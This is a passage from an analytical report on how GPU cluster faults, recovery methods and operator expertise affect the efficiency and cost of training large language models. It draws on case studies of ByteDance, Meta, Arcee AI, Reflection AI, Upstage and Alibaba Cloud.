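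*FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, reports that a GPU typically runs 80,000 to 100,000 hours between faults. This is compatible with the lower figures above because it excludes faults in the network, the storage and the rest of the machine, any of which can stop a job.

If both operators had Meta's Llama 3 rate of about 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption, the strong operator would lose 7.5% of the time on 4,096 GPUs and the weak one 14%, narrowing the gap from 33 percentage points to 7. But recovery can take longer than assumed for either operator. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that stops handled by automatic retries on the Solar Open cluster lasted a median of 1.9 hours.

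### SemiAnalysis's estimates of the full cost

Nanos and colleagues also estimate what lost time adds to a customer's total costs. In their pretraining scenario, a customer rents 5,184 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for three years and uses 4,096 of them for a single job. They compare three imaginary providers, each a rough average of several real ones, and assume all three charge the same price per GPU-hour.

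| Provider | Assumed recovery method | Time lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-rated neocloud | TorchPass, with 32 GPUs kept idle | 6.1% | 1.00 |
| Hyperscaler | Checkpointless training | 10.5% | 1.10 |
| Silver-rated neocloud | Checkpoint restart with hot spares | 20.9% | 1.15 |

The table compares fault-tolerance software as well as operators, because the customer uses different software with each operator. The neocloud with the Gold rating and the hyperscaler each appear to lose 5.5% to faults. Nanos and colleagues' published formula gives this figure if detecting a fault takes 15 minutes and switching to a spare takes another five. Almost all the difference between the two operators then comes from the 5% slowdown assumed for checkpointless training.

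The Silver figure of 20.9% is harder to explain. With the weak operator's inputs and hourly checkpoints, the same formula gives a loss of 48%. It gives 20.9% only if the hour spent detecting a failure is left out. A shorter checkpoint interval cannot explain the gap, since detection and restart alone would take up 34% of the time. Either the calculation omitted the hour or Nanos and colleagues entered a different figure from the one they describe. If the hour should be included, the Silver provider would cost nearly 40% more than the Gold one, not 15% more.

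Lost time explains little of the hyperscaler's extra 10%. Nanos and colleagues attribute the 10% mainly to support charges and the work of making Amazon's network fast. They assume an initial month of paid testing, then two engineers working on the network for one week every month. They call this "a critical assumption". The first month is also a small share of a three-year contract, whereas a newcomer that rents a cluster for three months and spends one of them on tuning uses a third of its rental before the real run begins.

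For small jobs, the operator's skill at handling faults hardly matters. In the second scenario, a research team rents 2,048 GPUs but runs jobs of about 64 each, so a fault stops only a small part of the cluster. The losses range from 0.23% to 0.96%. The hyperscaler costs 61% more than the Gold neocloud, mostly because its GPUs, software and storage are more expensive. In the third scenario, the customer runs finished models on single machines and sends each failed request to another machine. Even if the weak provider takes eight hours to repair a machine, faults add only about 0.5% to the cost.

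These results all come from a model. SemiAnalysis sells data on GPU rental prices and cloud costs, and it offers the calculators free on its cloud ratings website. The model's inputs draw on the firm's own tests and interviews with more than 150 cloud customers, but the firm had no systematic measurements of how often machines failed. In the same article, it asked readers to send in their failure records. The prices date from August 2025 and have since risen.

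### ByteDance's results with its own engineers

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a system that engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built and run themselves. It covers two training runs on 9,600 GPUs, one lasting three months and the other one month. The share of time spent on useful training reached 97%, although it fell slightly towards the end of both runs and was lower in the shorter one.

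The system, called ByteRobust, reduces every term in the formula. It checks each machine's operating system every 2 seconds, its GPUs every 10 and its network connections every 30. A job without such checks would wait about ten minutes for a timeout. ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every training step, so almost no work has to be repeated after a failure. Saving these checkpoints slows training by less than 0.9%. Each machine keeps one copy in its own memory and another in the memory of a machine outside its working group, so the job doesn't have to fetch them from slow central storage.

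For restarts, ByteRobust keeps a few spare machines ready with the software already loaded. It sets their number from past failure rates so that there are enough 99% of the time, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines. The best cloud providers told SemiAnalysis that they hold back 2 to 6% of their machines as spares, though those pools serve many customers at once.

When a job hangs without an error message, ByteRobust records which line of code each machine has reached. Most will have stopped at the same place, so it identifies the machines that stopped elsewhere and the working group they share. It removes the whole group, typically eight machines, even though only one or two are likely to be faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the loss of healthy machines because thousands of other GPUs can resume training while the engineers look for the cause.

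ByteRobust uses a slower method to find a machine that makes occasional arithmetic errors. It divides the machines into groups, has each group rerun a small version of the job, and notes which group produces errors. It then regroups the machines and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the only one that was in both failing groups. With 24 machines, two rounds are enough. Runs in which the loss turned into a meaningless value still took an average of 71 minutes to fix, compared with 93 seconds for the most common kind of GPU error.

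Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in the longer run, or about one every 12 hours. If the 97% held throughout, each cost about 22 minutes. The strong operator in Nanos and colleagues' model, at 55 minutes per fault, would have lost about 7% of the time on such a run, and the weak one 14%. But their model would also predict a fault every 2.6 hours on a cluster of this size, and a loss of 35% even for the strong operator. ByteDance did better partly because its engineers recovered faster and partly because its faults seem to have been rarer. (Its count covers only the incidents resolved by ByteRobust's main methods, so the true number may be higher.)

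ByteDance's engineers could also change the training code, an advantage that a cloud company usually lacks. Twenty of the 175 incidents were deliberate stops to install new code. ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes until the next fault, so that the job stops once instead of twice. If a job keeps crashing after a change, ByteRobust restores the old code. Twelve incidents in the longer run ended this way.

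Better code brought a larger gain than better fault handling could have. ByteDance began both runs with a simple version of its software and improved it during training. The longer run ended 1.25 times as fast as it started, and the shorter one 1.58 times as fast. By comparison, cutting the time lost to faults from 15% to 3% would raise a cluster's output by 14%.

### Where restarting stops working

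Meta has obtained similar results on a larger cluster. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training while still using ordinary checkpoint restarts. At the failure rate they give, a fault came about every two and a half hours, so the job can have lost only five to eight minutes to each one.

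The same approach fails on 100,000 GPUs. At the fault rate assumed for the strong operator, a fault would occur every 15 minutes. Detecting it and restarting would take 25 minutes, so the next fault would usually occur before the job was running again. The formula gives an impossible loss of more than 100%, but in practice the job would make almost no progress.

Meta's own figures are close to this. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between faults at 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. After much work on faster restarts, a recovery still took up to ten minutes. A ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%, before counting any repeated work. The faults were also more frequent than the number of GPUs would suggest. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate per GPU, they would have come about every 50 minutes.

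Restarts get slower as a cluster grows. Setting up the connections between 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, but with 98,000 GPUs it took about 200 seconds, even though Meta had rewritten the software to speed this up. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. An operator who has learned to restart 4,000 GPUs quickly has had little reason to work on either problem.

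When a machine fails, Meta's method restarts only that machine's group of several thousand GPUs, as TorchFT does, while the other groups keep training. The returning group copies the current state of the model from a healthy group while the rest work on the next batch. It contributes a correction of zero to that batch and receives the other groups' corrections, so it finishes the step with the same model as they do. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three and raised useful time from 44% to 80%.

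Standard communication software could not add and remove groups in this way, so Meta had to write its own. Salpekar and colleagues found that the changes in batch size did not significantly harm learning, but they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated the result.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about very large jobs. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of the time on more than 100,000 GPUs. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) measured an 88-second recovery in *Leto* on 64 GPUs with in-memory checkpoints and prepared spares. They calculate that the same recovery time would take up about 10.6% of the time on 131,072 GPUs, where Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 14 minutes.

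At this size, the training program has to keep running while part of the cluster is unavailable, and a cloud company's repair staff alone can't provide that. Some products are designed to do this, including Amazon's checkpointless training, but the results Amazon has reported for it come from somewhat more than 1,000 GPUs, far short of this size.

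## How have newcomers fared with rented clusters?

Newcomers rarely rent close to 100,000 GPUs. The best-documented newcomer, the San Francisco company Arcee AI, rented 2,048. With help from an outside operator, it released a 400-billion-parameter model about six months after deciding to build one. It lost about ten days to a training problem unrelated to hardware failures. The evidence that paid help works is encouraging but limited, because few other newcomers have described their runs in such detail.

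### Arcee's earlier runs

Arcee started in 2023 by adapting other developers' models to its customers' data. Its technical chief, Lucas Atkins, told the AI newsletter Interconnects that 64 GPUs were enough for that work. Arcee also tried Trainium, Amazon's own chip, which it used to continue training small existing models on specialised text, according to AWS's *Arcee AI Case Study*.

Arcee released AFM-4.5B, its first model trained from scratch, in July 2025. *Announcing the Official Launch of AFM-4.5B* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the model has 4.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens of text. Arcee used Amazon's HyperPod with 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to its *Deep Dive AFM-4.5B the First Arcee Foundational Model*. Atkins concluded that a team can have everything it needs on paper and still face tremendous difficulties.

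Arcee then decided to build a much larger model, Trinity Large, and trained two smaller ones on the way. Trinity Nano has 6 billion parameters and Trinity Mini 26 billion. Nano started on 256 GPUs and Mini on 64, and both ended up on 512 H200s, Nano for just over 30 days and Mini for about 45. Arcee chose Mini's size so that problems would show up before they became expensive.

Arcee had a lot of trouble fine-tuning its Nano and Mini models on its old 64-GPU cluster, so for Large it added fine-tuning to the main training software and ran it on the big cluster.

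Arcee was no longer a beginner when it trained Trinity Large, but the scale was new to it. In its launch post, which Interconnects quotes, the company admits that it had "never pretrained anything remotely like this before". Trinity Large needed about six times as much arithmetic as AFM-4.5B and seven times as much as Mini, using the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token.

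### Who did the work

Press reports describe Arcee as a 30-person lab, and Atkins says 13 of its staff worked on Trinity Large every day. But many of the people who made the model worked elsewhere.

Prime Intellect, a company that manages GPU clusters and develops training software, ran the machines for all three Trinity models. Its engineers did much more than replace GPUs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) names 23 main authors, and seven of them, including the first two, work for Prime Intellect. Matej Sirovatka, the first author, gave a talk about the run. His slides, *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, cover how to split the model across the GPUs and set up the software, which a cloud provider would normally leave to the customer.

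DatologyAI, a data company, chose and prepared all the pretraining text. It generated more than 8 trillion tokens of that text by having models rewrite web pages, code and scientific material. The technical report credits 30 people at DatologyAI, about as many as Arcee employed.

Arcee contributed the design of the model, most of the fine-tuning and a willingness to take risks. It spent about two months on the design and borrowed methods that had worked for other developers, but had no time to test each one properly. For example, it chose Muon, a relatively new optimiser, largely because the Chinese developer Moonshot had just used it for Kimi, a successful large model. Everyone also relied on free software, above all TorchTitan, a training program from the PyTorch project.

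Arcee bought help with building the cluster, keeping it running and making the training fast. It may also have bought some judgement about the run, since Prime Intellect's engineers were there when the learning went wrong. The technical report doesn't attribute individual decisions to either company.

### New chips, new faults

Trinity Large ran on Nvidia's B300s, which were so new that neither the chips nor the software worked properly at first. Atkins says only B300s were fast enough for Arcee to train a model of this size by January 2026.

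The first problem was PyTorch. Early test versions of its next release did not fully support the B300, and later ones supported it but ran more slowly. Sirovatka recalls losing 10% of the training speed after one upgrade. The engineers used binary search to find a good version, testing one from the middle of the range and then repeating the process on the half that contained the fault. A newer version later made training about 5% faster.

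The GPUs also failed intermittently, often with the same error codes. Updates to the firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) gradually reduced the failures, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Sirovatka, who had reason to praise the service, calls the cluster "not so stable" and warns that it is unpleasant to be a cluster's first user.

Prime Intellect's engineers handled the failures simply. They kept spare machines, made restarts faster and set an alarm to go off if the job went three minutes without completing a training step. Steps averaged about 20 seconds, so the alarm allowed for eight or nine missed steps. They decided against TorchFT, which Sirovatka dismisses as "nice in theory", and instead restarted the whole job when something broke.

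An alarm like this costs little and can save a lot of training time. The weak operator in Nanos and colleagues' model takes an hour to detect a fault. With hourly checkpoints, it would lose about 24% of its time on 2,048 GPUs, and detecting faults in three minutes would cut that loss to 11%. But Sirovatka and colleagues give no goodput figure, so readers can't check how much time Prime Intellect saved in practice.

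### Ten bad days

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to four of them. Each token therefore uses only 13 billion of the 400 billion parameters, which reduces the computation needed to run the model. However, the router may send nearly all tokens to the same few experts, and the others then stop learning.

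In each of Arcee's first few attempts, the loss fell normally, and Atkins says the graphs looked much like those from Mini and Nano. But after about a trillion tokens, the load on the experts became more and more uneven until some collapsed, and the model stopped improving. At the final run's average speed, a trillion tokens took about two days, so the team had to wait that long to find out whether a fix had worked.

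The smaller runs had shown no sign of trouble, probably because Large sent each token to a smaller share of its experts. It used one in 64, while Nano and Mini used 8 of 128, or one in 16.

The team first tried small changes, including a lower learning rate. Each helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again. With rented time running out, the engineers made six changes at once:

- a new rule for balancing the load between experts;
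- a more precise number format in place of a faster 8-bit one;
- a penalty, called z-loss, to stop some of the model's internal values from growing too large;
- a second penalty for using the experts unevenly within a single stretch of text;
- six ordinary layers, instead of three, before the first layer with experts;
- a block on connections between unrelated documents in the same stretch of text.

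The balancing rule shows how delicate such choices can be. After every batch, the standard rule pushes each overloaded expert down and each underused expert up by the same fixed amount. An expert that is 1% short of work gets the same push as one that is 90% short, so the balance never quite settles. Arcee's rule gives larger pushes for larger imbalances. At the settings used for Large, an expert 1% short would get about 2% of the maximum push, and one 90% short would get about 95%. The software also smooths the pushes by averaging them over recent batches. Arcee had tested the rule only briefly and on a very small scale.

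After the six changes, the experts stayed balanced and the run finished. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which one fixed the problem. They also report that a bug had set the weight of the z-loss penalty to zero, so the run must have recovered without it. They switched the penalty on partway through the run, at a hundredth of the planned strength, because anything stronger disrupted training.

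Atkins remembers the first ten days of the big run as the bad ones. Ten days on 2,048 GPUs would cost about $2 million at the $4 per GPU-hour that Nanos and colleagues assume. A team with more experience with very sparse models might have avoided some of that cost, but Arcee's outside engineers did not prevent the collapse. A cloud provider that promised only working machines would have met its contract throughout.

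### How good was Trinity Large?

Arcee's Trinity Large was about as good as its target, GLM 4.5, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released six months earlier, in July 2025. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large's scores were competitive with those of GLM 4.5's base version. It uses less than half as many parameters per token, which makes it cheaper to run.

The first release, in January 2026, was less impressive as a product. Arcee called it a preview because the company had spent most of its cluster time on pretraining and had little left for the later stages. The preview scored 24% on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. VentureBeat reports that some early users found it "underwhelming" for multi-step tasks.

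Arcee then trained the model in reasoning for a few more months and released it as Trinity-Large-Thinking. This version scored 96% on the same mathematics problems, so the pretraining had evidently produced a sound base. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it scored 63%, compared with 76% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On graduate-level science questions it scored 76%, compared with 84% for Google's widely used open model Gemma 4. Trinity was a respectable open model for early 2026, but it did not catch up with the leading closed models.

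### What did it cost?

In the launch post that Interconnects quotes, Arcee says the often-cited $20 million paid for four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data and storage. Trinity has three sizes, so the fourth model is presumably AFM-4.5B. VentureBeat instead applies the figure to "a single 33-day training run", as does its earlier article *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. The Decoder also gives about $20 million for the base model.

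The arithmetic supports Arcee's version. A run of 33 days on 2,048 GPUs takes 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $6.5 million at $4 each. The run alone would have cost $20 million only if Arcee had paid more than $12 per GPU-hour. Nano and Mini together used at most 920,000 GPU-hours on older chips, or under $4 million at the same price. That leaves about $10 million of the $20 million, a plausible amount for failed attempts, fine-tuning, data, staff and the fourth model.

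It was still a dangerous bet for a company that had raised just under $50 million. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Interconnects that the models took 65 to 70% of its capital. The $20 million cost is only about 40% of the total raised, so he may have meant the money still in the bank. Arcee also stopped most of its paid customer work during the project because the same few people would have had to do both, and the $20 million doesn't include this lost income.

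### Reflection ran its own cluster

The closest comparison is with Reflection AI, an American start-up that rented machines but ran most of the operation itself. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, the company's first open model, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, and pretraining took 21.9 days.

Reflection had raised $2 billion, about 40 times as much as Arcee, and could afford to hire experienced people. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company, according to CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius*. GMI Cloud (2025), one of Reflection's suppliers, says Reflection's staff include people who worked on Google's PaLM and Gemini models.

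Reflection does not name the cloud company that supplied the machines for Beam, and it has had computing deals with at least three: GMI, Nebius and SpaceX. The provider repaired power faults, and outside partners fixed storage slowdowns. Reflection's own engineers wrote the scheduler, the health checks and the software that saved checkpoints. They made every repaired machine pass a test of at least two hours before it rejoined the cluster. Two people were on call at all times and recorded each failure and its fix in a shared logbook for the next shift.

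Even so, the job had to recover 103 times, about once every five hours. Several power failures stopped the whole cluster. When a network card failed, the job often hung without an error because of a bug in Nvidia's communication software, which Nvidia fixed in the next version. The job also crashed when login credentials expired mid-run. Reflection had already written a fix for that but left it out of the version it launched.

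Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training that counted towards the finished model. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, about a third of the remaining time.

For the last fifth of the training steps, the engineers relaunched the job with all their fixes. They had adjusted the alarms, changed how often the system saved checkpoints and improved the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%, a large improvement in under three weeks, although the final stretch lasted only 3.4 days and may have had fewer power problems by chance. If Reflection had reached 92% from the start, it would have saved between $1 million and $2 million of machine time at $4 per GPU-hour. An operator who already knew the cluster could have sold Reflection the knowledge behind much of that improvement.

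Reflection also measured lost time that goodput doesn't count. After a failure, the job typically resumed in just under ten minutes, but it took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Including the slow warm-up, a typical restart lost about an hour. Nineteen times, the job crashed again before it had finished speeding up.

| Run | Staff's earlier experience | Who ran the cluster | GPUs | Time | Main trouble reported |
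|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee's AFM-4.5B | Adapting other developers' models | Amazon, through HyperPod | 512 H200s | Released July 2025; start unclear | Large but unspecified difficulties |
| Arcee's Trinity Nano and Mini | One model trained from scratch | Prime Intellect | Up to 512 H200s each | About 30 and 45 days of training | Fine-tuning on the old cluster |
| Arcee's Trinity Large | Three smaller models | Prime Intellect | 2,048 B300s | Six months from decision to preview | Immature software, GPU faults, collapsed experts |
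| Reflection's Beam | Staff from Google's large projects | Mostly Reflection; provider repaired hardware | 6,144 GB300s | At least 11 months | Power failures, hangs, slow storage |

The 11 months for Beam run from November 2025, when GMI announced that Reflection had built its training software, to the model's release in October 2026. Reflection must have started earlier, so Arcee was faster by a wide margin. But Beam is a better model. It scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 91% on the science questions where Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking scored 76%. Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, with about 10,500 GPUs.

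By a rough estimate, Arcee, a small company with a hired operator, came fairly close to Reflection, a rich one with experienced staff, in how efficiently it used its chips. By the six-operations rule, Trinity Large needed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Arcee's 2,048 GPUs could in theory have done ten times as many in 33 days, so it got about 10% of their maximum output. The same calculation gives about 13% for Reflection. Arcee's figure would be higher if the 33 days include its failed attempts, and its sparser model was harder to run quickly.

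### Would we hear about the failures?

Companies that fail to train a model seldom publish a technical report about it. If 30 start-ups rented clusters and ten produced something worth releasing, readers would find ten reports of success, just as they would if only ten had tried and all had succeeded. Arcee could easily have been one of the companies that published nothing. It warned in its launch post that it did not have "infinite retries", and if its six simultaneous changes had not worked, it might have run out of rented time without a model to release.

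Even successful companies tend to leave their failures until late in their reports. Sirovatka and colleagues write in their summary that all three of Arcee's Trinity models finished training with no sudden jumps in the loss. They mention the runs that collapsed only in the discussion near the end. Both accounts are true, because the summary describes the runs that finished, but someone who read only the first page would underestimate the trouble Arcee had.

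Sellers have even more reason to be selective about what they report. NVIDIA presents Trinity Large as a success story for its chips, networking and software, with Prime Intellect as the partner. GMI promised Reflection "unmatched speed and reliability" before the work had begun, so the promise isn't evidence of how the cluster performed. We don't know whether GMI supplied the cluster that kept losing power. The most useful evidence comes from embarrassing admissions, such as Sirovatka's about his company's unstable cluster or Reflection's about its forgotten fix.

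A customer's experienced staff could also explain any success that a cloud company claims. GMI or Nebius could cite Beam as proof that their customers can train large models, but Reflection's engineers had helped train large models at Google. Reflection found that the number of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own software, so the supplier mattered. But Reflection's engineers determined how quickly the job recovered, and they brought habits such as keeping a logbook and rehearsing each launch on fewer machines.

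The two explanations are hard to separate in Arcee's case because the service consisted largely of experienced people. Seven engineers who knew how to run a cluster worked on the model for months, and their working for Prime Intellect rather than Arcee made little difference to the training. It will matter when Arcee trains its next model, since Prime Intellect can assign those engineers to someone else.

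We also can't tell how these newcomers would have done without help. Arcee used Amazon's service for one model and Prime Intellect's for the next three, but it changed the chips and the model design at the same time, so the results don't show which service was better. Upstage, whose Solar Open was part of a Korean national project, also had outside companies running its cluster, so its results don't show how a newcomer would do alone. The evidence is even weaker for newcomers who avoid Nvidia. Arcee used Trainium only to extend existing small models, and it chose Nvidia chips every time it trained a model from scratch.

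### Small runs by current standards

Arcee and Reflection both trained on far fewer GPUs than the largest developers use. Meta's job ran on about 32,000 GPUs, 16 times as many as Arcee used and five times as many as Reflection used, and Meta has tested its fault-tolerant method on 98,000. The largest Llama 3 model of 2024 took about 19 times as much GPU time as Arcee's Trinity Large, based on the figure on Meta's model card, although each of Meta's chips was only about half as fast as Arcee's.

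The difference in size also changes which skills a newcomer would need to buy. At the fault rate that Nanos and colleagues assume for a strong operator, a job on 2,048 GPUs stops about twice a day. Prime Intellect's engineers could restart everything each time without losing too much time, and they were probably right not to use TorchFT. Reflection used the same approach on three times as many GPUs, and its slow warm-ups were already wasting a serious amount of time. On 100,000 GPUs, where Meta expects a fault every 18 minutes, a job that took 34 minutes to return to full speed would almost never run at full speed.

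## Which problems can an outside operator not solve alone?

An outside operator can usually find and replace a broken machine without the customer's help. It needs that help when the customer's program uses working machines badly, because some of the evidence is in the program. It also can't decide for the customer whether a model is learning the right things. When a chip is new, nobody has operating experience with it to sell.

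Upstage ran into all of these limits while training Solar Open between August and December 2025. It ran the cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs with SK Telecom, Lablup, Nvidia and VAST Data. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, Lablup's account of the run, the five organisations fed their measurements into one monitoring system, so engineers could compare the training program, scheduler, network and storage on a single timeline. Customers and suppliers rarely share so much data, but sharing may have been easier here because the run was part of a national project led by South Korea's science ministry.

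### The eight-hour start

Solar Open's training text loaded well in tests on up to four machines but took more than eight hours to load on all 60, and none of the five organisations could explain the delay from its own data. The training program's logs showed only that training was late to start. The storage system's figures didn't show which pattern of requests caused the delay. Each machine was receiving roughly 4 to 10 gigabytes a second, which looked normal for a single machine.

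The engineers found the cause by comparing these records. Upstage had designed its program to read long, continuous stretches of data, but the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests. A storage system has to look up where data is before sending it, and the part that does this had handled the requests from four machines but was overwhelmed by those from 60.

The fix changed both the program and the storage system. Each GPU's copy of the program had been loading the whole dataset and keeping only its own share. Upstage changed it to open only the files that contained that share. Engineers made the storage system delete files in the background and adjusted how far ahead it read. Loading then took less than eight minutes.

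Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* attributes the fix to the new way of reading files and doesn't mention the storage changes, while Lablup credits both. Neither company reports testing one change without the other. A rough calculation suggests that Upstage's new way of reading files mattered a great deal. If 60 machines had each received 4 gigabytes a second for eight hours, they would have read about 7 petabytes, three times what the storage could hold, which would have meant reading the same data repeatedly.

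Lablup concludes that no single team could have found the cause, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the software that managed the cluster and collected some of the shared measurements. An engineer who had seen the same fault elsewhere might have guessed the cause from the delay alone. Still, the shared data clearly helped, and the diagnosis stopped where they were missing. When the job saved a checkpoint, each write request spent 93% of its time in a queue. Lablup had measurements only from the machines' side, so it couldn't tell whether the queue was forming there or inside VAST's storage.

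### Slow programs on healthy machines

Upstage also lost speed to its own software. When it went from 16 machines to 60, each GPU's output fell 22%, from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267. That is equivalent to losing 13 of the 60 machines.

The cause was the way Upstage had divided the model. Each GPU held one piece and had to fetch the others from the rest of the cluster, which took longer as the cluster grew. Upstage split the 60 machines into six groups of ten and gave each group a complete copy of the model. Most of the traffic then stayed inside a group, and output recovered to 5,400.

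An experienced operator might have suggested this, since the heavy network traffic was visible and TorchTitan, the training software, already offered the option. But Upstage lost 13.7% to a data-type error that no operator could have seen without reading the code, because a GPU that does its arithmetic in a needlessly precise format looks fully busy. TorchTitan was also rearranging data for a feature that Upstage had switched off, and skipping those steps gained another 14.5%.

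(Multiplied together, the gains that Upstage lists would have doubled its speed, but the speed rose by only 80%, from 4,000 to 7,200. The main reason is that Upstage measured the gain from regrouping against the low point of 4,267.)

Upstage wasn't unusually careless. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sorted nine months of slow training jobs on Alibaba Cloud's roughly 100,000 GPUs by cause. Hardware caused 44%, customers' code 26% and configuration 22%, and the engineers never explained the other 7%. Ordinary monitoring could diagnose only 30% of the cases. These percentages are all close to multiples of 1/27, so there may have been as few as 27 cases.

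One job can have faults in both the cloud company's infrastructure and the customer's code. In a conference talk on the same work, Guan, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a customer training a video model on 3,400 GPUs. Fixing the network made the job 10.3% faster. The customer's program was also running too many data-loading processes, which slowed the job by 3.6%, and giving some GPUs more video to process than others, which slowed it by 20.5%. A cloud company that fixed only its own network would have delivered less than a third of the possible gain.

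### Restarts that failed

Restarting a failed job is easier to sell because software can do it without understanding the program. Lablup's software waits about ten minutes after a failure and tries again. In 73 days of records, Lablup found that four of 12 series of automatic retries (33.3%) got training going again, while 13 of 104 sessions that people started by hand (12.5%) reached training.

The comparison favors the software, as Lablup partly concedes, because a series could include many attempts. Four of the 61 retries in the 12 series succeeded, which is under 7%, or about half the manual rate. That figure understates the software's performance because one series failed 30 times in a row; without that series, the rate is 13%, about the same as by hand. With only 12 series, the true success rate for a series could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Lablup is also assessing its own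 product, and its contracts prevent it from releasing the records.

Automatic retries are more likely to save time. Stops that they ended lasted a median of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for stops that people ended. The first figure comes from only four stops, but the difference is plausible because software can retry overnight, whereas one manual recovery took 53 hours.

Most of the eight failed series had software or network faults that a restart couldn't fix. The 30 consecutive failures came after 25 hours of normal training, and somebody needed to find out what had changed. Lablup puts the time lost to failed retries at about 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of training time. Since the run took 1,294 hours, Lablup must mean 35 hours of the whole cluster, or about 17,000 GPU-hours. Two other automatic recoveries took 3 and 10 hours because engineers had replaced faulty hardware but nobody had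 renewed the GPU licences, so the machines couldn't rejoin the cluster.

Slow machines were harder to deal with than broken ones. Three machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions, but none of them appears among the ten failures that Lablup traced through GPU error codes. Machine 71 appears most often in that group, with three failures. The operators suspected that the three frequently excluded machines were slow. To confirm this, they needed the time taken by each training step, which the training program could have recorded after a simple change to its settings.

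Choosing a good checkpoint interval also required both companies. The operator knew how often the job failed, but the interval was set in the customer's program, which saved every 133 minutes for most of the run. Lablup later calculated that 45 minutes would have been best, because each save took only about 18 seconds. By the same calculation, the shorter interval would have reduced the time spent on saving and repeated work from 2.2% to 1.3% of the run, a difference of about 11 hours.

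### Code that operators may not see

Upstage let its suppliers see how its program was behaving, which customers of a public cloud usually don't do. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains why Alibaba Cloud couldn't copy a ByteDance diagnostic system that monitors important parts of the training code. ByteDance can use the system because it trains its own models, but no outside customer would let a cloud provider monitor or change its code. Even telling the provider which parts were important could reveal confidential details of the model.

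Alibaba's engineers often try to reproduce a customer's problem with a similar open model. Guan and colleagues report that this takes days to months, and that the 7% of cases they never explained were ones they couldn't reproduce. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, says that some diagnoses take days partly because each tool covers only one layer of the system.

Engineers can solve some very hard problems alone when they can reproduce the fault. Dong and colleagues describe a job on about 1,500 GPUs that kept failing. The engineers reproduced the failure with a standard model, then tested smaller and smaller sets of machines to locate the fault. No set failed by itself, so they reasoned that the fault must be in the switches that carry traffic between the sets. One switch was silently dropping packets larger than a kilobyte, which the routine network test had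 missed because it used packets of only 64 bytes. The engineers' experience with networks let them solve the problem without the customer's code.

Alibaba's engineers couldn't reproduce a few rare faults with standard models, so they had to work closely with customers to solve them. Partly for that reason, they developed a way to locate faults during training without reading the training code. They replaced the communication library, the separate software that GPUs use to exchange data, with a version that counts exchanges. If most GPUs have started their 1,001st exchange and one has started only 1,000, that GPU stopped while it was computing. If all of them have started the exchange but one can't finish sending its data, the engineers examine the network around it.

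Dong and colleagues report that this raised the share of failures they could locate during a run from 77% to nearly 100%. For confidentiality reasons, their results come from one of Alibaba's own training projects, so they don't show how well the method works for customers who keep their training details private. The method also doesn't identify why a machine failed.

Customers can't see everything either, because clouds usually rent out virtual machines that hide parts of the hardware. In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) ran a communication process on the side of a machine far from its network card, and the job took 10.5% longer on two older GPUs. The customer may not be able to see the layout that causes this delay, while the operator can't see that the training steps have slowed. Chen and colleagues propose a system that recognises such faults from hardware readings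 alone, but only if engineers have already added them to its library.

Missing information also makes planning harder. *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (2025) points out that software for dividing a model among GPUs needs a map of the network, which cloud providers don't give their customers. Upstage's groups of ten machines are one such division. A cloud provider, in turn, may not know which of a customer's machines are working on the same job. *LLMPrism* (2025) proposes working this out from the traffic between the machines. Dong and colleagues complain about their customers' secrecy, but they won't publish the full list of measurements that Alibaba uses.

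Guan and colleagues offer a compromise in which the customer adds one line to its training program to load Alibaba's diagnostic tool. When training slows down, the tool briefly records how long each function takes and how heavily it uses the hardware. The tool reduces about 3 gigabytes of records per GPU to 30 kilobytes and sends only this summary for comparison with the other GPUs. The provider doesn't need to see the code, but it does learn something about how the program behaves.

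The customer's part of the system also needs hardware readings that it normally has no permission to access. Alibaba gives that permission to a separate helper program, which passes the readings on through a shared folder. This compromise still requires the customer and the provider to trust each other, and Chen and colleagues object that it creates security risks and is impractical in a public cloud.

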